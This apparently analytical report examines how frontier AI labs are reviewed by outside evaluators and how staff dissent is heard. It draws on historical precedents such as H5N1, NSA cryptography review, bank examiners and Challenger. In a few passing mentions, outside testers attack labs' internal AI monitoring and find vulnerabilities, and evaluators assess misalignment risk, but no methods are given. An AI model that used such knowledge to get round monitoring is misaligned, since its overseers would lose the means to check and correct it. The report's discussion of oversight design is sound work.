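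On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. In February the World Health Organization gathered 22 people in Geneva, who favoured eventually publishing both papers in full and extending the pause. The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both were in print by the end of June. The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, although those who relied on American money had to wait for new funding rules before resuming.

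The board had several reasons to change its mind. Fouchier's team had explained that its virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports suggested. Officials had also failed to find a practical and legal way to share the details with only some people, so the choice was closer to publishing everything or nothing. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that the agenda and choice of speakers had favoured publication. The NIH, which ran the board's office and had funded the research, rejected the charge. Even if the NIH was right, a funder shouldn't organise the review of research it paid for.

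When the board first read the papers, the viruses were already in laboratory freezers. Its advice could no longer affect the chance that a virus would escape, which some critics thought was the greater danger. It could still affect who learned the methods, although hundreds of people had already heard Fouchier speak and others had read the manuscripts. Refusing publication would also have hurt the scientists more than refusing a grant, because they had already done the work.

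The late review still made the authors explain their results more carefully, and the dispute led to better rules. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to look for dangerous projects among the research they funded, and in February 2013 the health department began reviewing certain H5N1 proposals before paying for them. The NIH could have asked the same questions before it funded the two studies.

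Reviewers who first see an AI model after training face a similar problem. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and relied mainly on information Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. A review at that stage can delay a release or change its terms. But the weights already exist, so someone could steal them, and the company has already paid for the training.

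### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Codes are a different kind of hazard because the danger lies almost entirely in the knowledge, so a review before publication can still come in time to prevent harm. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had almost no competition in cryptography research until the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing powerful new methods of encryption.

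In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography research, or discussing it at international meetings, might break arms export law. The agency said he had acted on his own. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent, then withdrew it after protests. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted some control over publication but agreed to look for a compromise. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group that included the NSA's general counsel and researchers nominated by professional societies.

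In February 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes or a delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, and could still ignore the outcome. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names proposed by the head of the National Academy of Sciences.

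Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought the restraints were unnecessary and would discourage research that banks and other businesses increasingly needed to protect their data. He said the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. He was right that ordinary users needed strong codes. He also had good reason to distrust the NSA as a reviewer, because an agency that reads other people's messages benefits when good encryption stays unpublished.

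The NSA adopted the system. Some researchers sent the agency their papers, and it seldom asked for changes. Academic cryptography kept growing. Cooperation probably helped the researchers avoid a compulsory law, but the system could not stop someone who wanted to reveal a secret. In the late 1980s the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle describing two new ciphers. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. A reviewer then gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet in 1989. The government relied more on export controls, which had the force of law, until it relaxed most of them around 2000.

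The agency has now made a similar but broader request. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported, according to a summary on Digg, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks.

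In 1981 the agency wanted to read finished papers from researchers across a scattered field, whereas in 2026 it reportedly wanted two companies to stop doing the research. The 2026 request is easier to make but affects much more, since the same research finds weak codes so that people can replace them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing down, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries. The 1981 plan at least let researchers appeal. If the agency and the two companies disagree about what to withhold, a panel that includes independent cryptographers would be better placed to judge than any of them, since each has its own interests.

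### Examiners inside banks

When Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, he cited banking as a precedent. Two federal regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, permanently assign teams of examiners to the largest American banks. Many examiners have worked inside the banks. The law entitles them to see almost any record, and their agencies can order changes, restrict dividends, impose fines and remove executives. A bank can't dismiss its examiners. The regulator sets the fees that the bank pays toward supervision, so the bank can't cut the examiners' budget either.

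These powers did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why the bank's supervisors had not acted sooner. Beim's report found that they had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Examiners relied on bank staff for information and didn't want to damage the relationship. Inside the New York Fed, people sought consensus, softened conclusions as they passed them up the hierarchy, and feared contradicting their superiors. One person told Beim that, within three weeks on the job, they had seen examiners falling under a bank's influence.

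The report stayed confidential at first, and the problem may have continued afterward. The New York Fed assigned Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs in 2011 and fired her after seven months. She said it was for refusing to change her finding that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about the bank. But she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the recordings include superiors urging caution in dealing with Goldman.

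Supervision can fail for reasons other than deference. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had noticed many of the problems but did not force the bank to fix them in time.

There is also evidence that close supervision works. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in a Federal Reserve district, which get more of supervisors' time, with similar banks elsewhere. The banks that got more attention took less risk but did not grow more slowly or earn less. Bank failures such as those of 2008 are a poor guide to the average value of supervision, because nobody hears about the failures that examiners prevent.

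Regulators try to limit deference by moving examiners between banks. Federal law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave their agency, from working for a bank they recently supervised. AI companies could adopt both rules for embedded evaluators, though rotation is harder when only a handful of companies train frontier models and few people know how to evaluate them.

### What METR can do inside Anthropic

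Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the fullest account. The six have company computers, workspace and access to internal tools. They can see how Anthropic trains its models and whether its safeguards are operating, and Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

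The evaluators do not have access to some information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic argues that evaluators, who also work with its competitors, could leak architectural details by accident, and that these details rarely matter for assessing risk. It can make exceptions when they do. The six also work separately from METR's other staff.

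The concern about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator who works at several frontier labs is an attractive target for thieves.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes (see also Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). But it can remove information in agreed categories, and it has the final say on what belongs in them. METR can tell readers how much access it had and whether it thinks the removals were justified. Evaluators with less access get weaker rights. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, the company chooses what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish.

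METR has already used the right to describe removals. In its heavily redacted November assessment, it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly how much was missing. For that assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, not just the limited categories announced in October.

The terms Anthropic announced let METR observe, criticise and publish, but give it no power to stop a training run or a release. Criticism can still have an effect. After its criticism in May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February risk report. But revising a report is a much smaller concession than stopping a training run, so this is weak evidence that criticism alone would stop one.

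Outside testers have also found technical flaws that insiders missed. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March, and another did the same at OpenAI in October with someone from Redwood Research. Both times, the testers found new vulnerabilities. Since one or two people can do that in three weeks, the companies should pay for much more of this testing.

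### Whether METR is independent

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial test. It said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and the agreement for its Mythos 5.1 evaluation was unpaid. But METR isn't completely independent of AI companies. It acknowledges that they have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which they charge for model use, and it uses these for its research as well as its evaluations.

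Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

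Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote. They improved METR's right to publish but did not resolve the point about authority. No law requires Anthropic to keep METR, and because Anthropic alone invited it, the arrangement falls short of external review as defined above. The social ties are harder to judge. They may make METR gentler, but METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports several times, and many of the people with the right skills have worked alongside lab employees. The ties also weaken trust in METR among people who dislike that community. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have faced attacks over their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

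Accenture, a consulting firm and Anthropic's other main evaluator, raises the opposite concern. It has a business reputation to protect and no particular link to that movement, but Anthropic pays for its evaluation work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture could therefore lose a great deal by angering Anthropic.

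Anthropic admits that funding should not work this way. It would prefer money from the government or from a fund with several contributors, but neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Evaluators have begun work on broader standards. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions one, AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency.

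### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* used the phrase "morally binding", which means no court will enforce them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as instructions to the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The accord may become enforceable, because the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

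The accord was given deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will presumably apply. An auditor could turn out to lack the right skills, or a company could choose one that it expects to be lenient.

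Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord also doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm to check controls that the firm had helped design, or set the audit's scope so narrowly that it missed the largest risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from rules requiring accredited auditors, but the accord does leave these questions open.

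Accounting shows what can happen when a company has no independent outsider checking it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen stood to lose more than its audit fee by objecting to Enron's accounts. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, gave a committee of independent directors at each company the power to hire and dismiss the auditor, and created a board to inspect audit firms.

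AI companies could copy much of this without waiting for a law. The accord already calls for an independent committee of each company's board to oversee assessors' findings. If that committee also chose the auditor, set its fee and had to explain publicly any decision to dismiss it, the chief executive could not quietly replace an auditor that criticized the company. This would do less to protect outsiders from the company than to protect the auditor from management, because directors still have a duty to the company.

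### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Having several reviewers helps only if they tend to miss different things. Suppose a safety argument contains a serious flaw and each of three reviewers has a 50 percent chance of catching it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so at least one catches it 87.5 percent of the time. If they always err together, the second and third reviewers add nothing and the flaw gets through half the time. Two independent reviewers would catch it 75 percent of the time, so they are better than three who always err together.

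Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. If the three err together on half of all flaws and independently on the rest, they catch about 69 percent. Nobody has measured these rates for AI reviews, but the causes of shared errors are easy to identify. Reviewers who rely on the company's own test results will all miss any problem those tests miss. Reviewers who trained together, use the same methods or depend on the same funder may also overlook the same things.

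Anthropic's list of evaluators is less reassuring than its length suggests. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, while METR has concentrated on misalignment and automated research, so each chapter gets only one specialist check. In the spring, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed misalignment risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. A single reviewer can usefully compare companies, but any mistake in METR's method could affect all four assessments.

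The gain from independence also depends on how many reviewers must object to force a change. If three independent reviewers each catch a flaw half the time and a majority must object, they will stop it only half the time, no better than one reviewer. If a single objection is enough, they will stop it 87.5 percent of the time.

But reviewers also raise false alarms. Suppose each wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe training runs. If any one of the three can stop a run, they will stop about 27 percent of safe runs, compared with about 3 percent if two have to agree. A company could reasonably accept the higher rate for a short delay but not for a long one. A good rule would therefore let any reviewer halt a run briefly and require wider agreement to extend the halt.

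### Choosing the terms of a review

| Review | When it happens | Who picks the reviewers | Who pays | Can they publish? | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biosecurity board, H5N1 | After the experiments | The government | The government | Yes | No |
| NSA review of cryptography | Before publication | The NSA | The government | No | No |
| Resident bank examiners | Continuously | Regulators | Largely the banks and the Federal Reserve | Mostly only formal orders | Yes, through their agencies |
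| METR at Anthropic | Continuously | Anthropic | Mostly METR's funders | Yes, after redactions | No |

METR can criticise Anthropic in public but can't make the company do anything. Bank examiners work mostly in secret, though their agencies can force banks to change. That secrecy makes it harder to detect when examiners defer to banks, as the history of the Beim report shows. A good embedded evaluator would have both a right to publish and some power to intervene.

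Review should begin before a major training run starts, when the plan is still easy to change, and continue during the run. For this, evaluators need to see the planned rewards, network settings, monitoring and stopping conditions. A final review before release is still necessary because the model may not turn out as its developers expected. But companies should not make it the main review, as the NIH mistakenly did with H5N1.

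Outside evaluators should have close to an employee's access, with specific exceptions. They should be able to speak to staff privately, because access to more documents won't help if they don't know which ones to ask for. They may also need to ask the company many questions. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio received the unredacted version of Anthropic's February report and 110 pages of extra material for its pilot review, then asked the company more than 70 questions over two months. For the few kinds of information that remain off limits, an independent person should decide whether the company's reasons are good enough.

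The most capable evaluators are often the least independent, because they learned their skills at the labs or among friends who work there. Desai suggests combining people who understand how models behave with people who know how to examine controls and evidence. Such a team would be less likely to share a blind spot. At least one member should come from outside the AI safety community and have no commercial relationship with the company, even if that person needs time to learn the subject.

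Ideally, a company would neither appoint nor pay its own evaluator. Frontier labs could pay into a common fund in proportion to what they spend on training, and an independent body could use the money to appoint evaluators for fixed terms. An evaluator could then lose its job for leaking secrets or doing poor work, but not for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Companies would still need a way to object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest.

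*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes instead that government authorise several private bodies to certify AI companies. A company that opted in would get protection from some lawsuits over what users did with its models. Ball thinks competition would let the bodies try different methods, and includes safeguards against their competing to be the most lenient. That danger is serious. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and so moved to a regulator that many people considered weaker, and the next year it had to sell itself to Bank of America.

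Legal protection would at least give companies a reason to accept demanding review. But Amodei argues that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, in a passage that *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval. Amodei's position is safer while reviewers are still learning how to do the work, because legal protection based on a weak reviewer's certificate could leave victims without compensation.

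Evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their conclusions wherever they can. Cotra argues that this lets outside scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one without being noticed. It also gives competitors enough detail to copy good safety methods. Companies will always need to remove some evidence that would help attackers or rival developers, but they shouldn't make the final decision about what to remove. A second reviewer with access to the full report could check that each removal was necessary and that the published version was not misleading.

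The power to block is the hardest to grant, because mistaken delays are costly and reviewers who can stop work may come under heavy pressure not to. It can be limited at first. Suppose that any one of three evaluators could halt a training run for 14 days by stating a specific danger in writing, and that extending the halt required two of them. At the false alarm rate used above, the initial halts would delay safe runs by just under four days on average, which is a modest delay for a decision that might be impossible to reverse. A company could appeal an extended halt to a public body, which would have to publish its reasons if it let the run resume.

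## Hearing dissent inside the organisation

Outside evaluators rely heavily on employees, who usually notice problems first and know which documents matter. Employees can also take their objections straight to management. Depending on how much power they have, they may be able to make the decision-maker hear them, delay the decision, or block it. Experts objected to using the atomic bomb without warning in 1945, to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and to launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, but the people in charge went ahead each time.

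### The Franck report and Szilard's petition

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten, and some at the project's Chicago laboratory wondered whether to use the weapon at all. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard. In a report dated 11 June, they argued that other countries would soon build their own bombs, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control the weapons. They recommended first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

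Franck and Compton took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, so they left it at his office. Compton attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save by shortening the war. The government's committee on the bomb then asked for advice from its scientific panel of Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the physicist Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June they replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political or military questions. Oppenheimer later admitted that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". There is no good evidence that Stimson or President Truman ever read Franck's report.

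Szilard also tried to reach Truman. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), he first gave a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State and refused to pass it on. In July Szilard drafted a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb until the Allies had published their terms and Japan had had a chance to surrender. Between 65 and 150 people signed one version or another. At Oak Ridge, another of the project's sites, the military stopped the petition because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating it, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

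General Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who gave it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who gave it to Groves. The order to use the bomb went out on 25 July. Groves didn't send the petition to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

It is hard to know how many scientists agreed with Szilard, because most people on the project didn't know they were building a bomb and so couldn't have signed his petition. In July Compton arranged a poll of 150 scientists in Chicago. Only 15 percent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest. The most popular choice, with 46 percent, was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Such a demonstration could have meant anything from a warning shot to the destruction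 of a city.

After the war Groves looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard and found none. The less famous signatories of Szilard's petition had less protection. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few of them worked on weapons again, because many could not get a security clearance and others no longer wanted to do weapons work.

### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

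The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller and others wanted the United States to respond with a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, whose members included Fermi, Conant and Isidor Rabi, another Nobel laureate.

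At the end of October all eight members present advised against a crash programme. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years, but the design then under study might need a lot of tritium, and reactors that made tritium would make less plutonium for ordinary bombs. They also thought that a bomb with no upper limit on its power would be useful mainly for killing civilians, and that America's atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet attack.

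The members disagreed about what to do next. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the country should never build the weapon, which might become a means of genocide. Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing" but made their opposition conditional. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought scientists could detect a test by any country that broke it.

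The commissioners voted three to two against the programme. But Teller, the military and powerful members of Congress lobbied for it, and Truman asked two cabinet members and the commission's chair to advise him. They met him on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided in about seven minutes to go ahead.

The committee was right to doubt the existing design. Calculations in 1950 showed that it would probably not work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better design in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. It is less clear whether restraint would have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have treated an American offer to hold back as a trick or a sign of stupidity.

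Oppenheimer's advice later counted against him. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance. Its general manager, the same Nichols who had handled Szilard's petition, sent him a list of charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his past ties to communists. A review board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb had disturbed the majority. In June 1954 the commissioners agreed by four to one, citing defects of character and his associations and saying that his opinions on the bomb were not the reason. The Secretary of Energy annulled the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair, but Oppenheimer had died in 1967, and other government scientists had long since seen that an adviser could lose his clearance after giving unwelcome advice.

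### The call of 27 January 1986

The engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, raised a narrower objection. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments. On 27 January 1986 the engineers heard that the next morning would be unusually cold at the Florida launch site. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and they feared that the rings would seal too slowly and let hot gas escape.

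At 8:45 that evening, Eastern time, Thiokol's engineers and managers in Utah held a telephone conference with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, explained the danger. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch, when gas had got past some of the rings.

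NASA's managers strongly opposed the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it, though he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He also made the reasonable objection that gas had got past a ring on a warm day too. The engineers had compared only the flights with damage. If they had included the others, they could have shown damage on all four launches below 65°F (18°C) but on only three of about twenty warmer ones.

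Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then voted to launch, without asking the engineers to vote.

At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed and faxed it. NASA asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and no one spoke. The officials with final authority over the launch never learned that Thiokol had first advised against it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

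McDonald and Boisjoly told the presidential commission what had happened, and Thiokol then took away much of their responsibility. After members of Congress protested, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint.

### A technical authority for the shuttle

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue their requests. The board that investigated the accident noticed that before both losses, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

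The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide alone whether to allow exceptions, and verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. In effect, a manager who wanted to fly with a part that didn't meet requirements would have needed permission from engineers who gained nothing from an early launch.

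NASA set up a version of this in 2005, run by its chief engineer. The next year it gave most of the authority to engineering managers at its field centres, who were closer to the work but also to the pressures of the programme. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety declared that *Discovery* was not ready, because foam could still break off its tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely. NASA still has technical authorities, who can formally appeal to the administrator, but a project manager may go ahead at risk while an appeal is pending.

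### Who could be heard, delay or block

| Dissenters | Did the final decision-maker hear them? | Could they delay it? | Could they block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck's committee and Szilard, 1945 | No | No | No |
| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | Yes, through the commission | No, though Truman took three months | No |
| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | No | Only during the call | No, but their managers could |
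| Technical authority as proposed in 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by refusing an exception |
| NASA's chief engineer and head of safety, 2006 | Yes | No | No |

In 1945 and 1986, the objections had to pass through people who could stop them or leave them out. A lab could avoid this with fairly little effort by attaching written objections, unedited, to the file that the chief executive and board read before a training run. The advisers of 1949 had something close to this, but the decision didn't change. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a similar position because the chief executive can overrule it.

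Thiokol's managers could have blocked the Challenger launch in 1986, since NASA's George Hardy had said he wouldn't launch against their company's advice, but the company depended on NASA for business. A lab should therefore give the power to block to someone who doesn't answer to the people responsible for the schedule.

It should also limit this power to technical questions. Engineers are the best people to judge whether an O-ring will seal, but whether to build a hydrogen bomb is mostly a political question, on which physicists deserve a hearing but not a veto. Similarly, a lab's head of monitoring could have the right to block a training run until the system for stopping it has passed its tests, but should have no veto over whether the company builds more capable models at all.

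### What researchers have changed

AI researchers have had some influence without any of these formal powers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California.

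An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company's positions depended on what it saw its technology doing. Executives also had political reasons to change course, since the public had turned against AI and some regulation looked inevitable. Employees may overstate their influence and executives may understate it, so it's hard to say how much of the change the researchers caused.

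These concessions were fairly cheap. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost more than $25 million every five hours, on average. No one has publicly shown that researchers' objections alone stopped a frontier training run.

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, tried to have a larger effect by leaving. He resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought their safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful systems. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

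Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. This support made Coxon harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee. In October, The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the city council, which was considering several AI bills. Despite this public audience, Anthropic had no obligation to answer him.

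### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required. It later told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it didn't publish the details.

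Korbak, Balesni and Wang gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although "Talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said she was told it was for opening an executive's email. Their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that she had access for recruiting, had asked for it to be removed, and reported the mistake within minutes.

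All three had posted about AI safety in the weeks before. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he could say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The company's tolerance of such posts suggests that opinions alone were not the problem. But rules about sensitive information can also be a pretext, because anyone who works closely with outside evaluators may break one. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which account is right.

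The letter's most useful request is for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. Korbak and colleagues say that internal policies were still developing during the unprecedented Hugging Face investigation. If so, a conscientious employee could have broken a rule without knowing it. OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with their recommendations and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. In November it began its embedded assessments by four outside organisations, so the dismissals did not end outside review, although the three had feared they might.

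The dismissals may have discouraged others from speaking up, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Suppose 200 employees can read a risk report, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of noticing a serious flaw and reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 87 percent. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance, the overall chance falls to about 63 percent. Management would probably not notice the drop, because it would see only fewer complaints.

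A company could reduce this fear by letting an independent reviewer see the evidence in confidence before it dismisses anyone who works on safety. The reviewer could then say publicly whether the stated reason was genuine. The company could still suspend the employee's access to its systems immediately if there was a real danger of a leak.

### Legal protection and its gaps

American law protects most private employees who report that their employer has broken the law. Except in New York, it is less helpful to someone who reports a danger that no law forbids, which is often the position of an AI researcher. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee for warning the government beforehand about the risk of the Hugging Face break-in.

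The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) fills part of this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk and some thefts of model weights. These employees can report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if their company has broken no law. Older Californian law protects other employees if they report a violation, including a violation of SB 53.

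That second protection also covers employees who report that their company has broken its own safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. A framework with fewer commitments narrows what employees can report.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors and officers each quarter. A director or officer accused in a report does not receive it. In court, an employee must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps the employee because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

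The protection still has serious gaps. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that employees can rarely predict the exact harm from a new technology. The law is also unclear about how many employees count as responsible for these risks. Someone who designs rewards for reinforcement learning might notice a danger before the safety team does, yet fall outside the definition.

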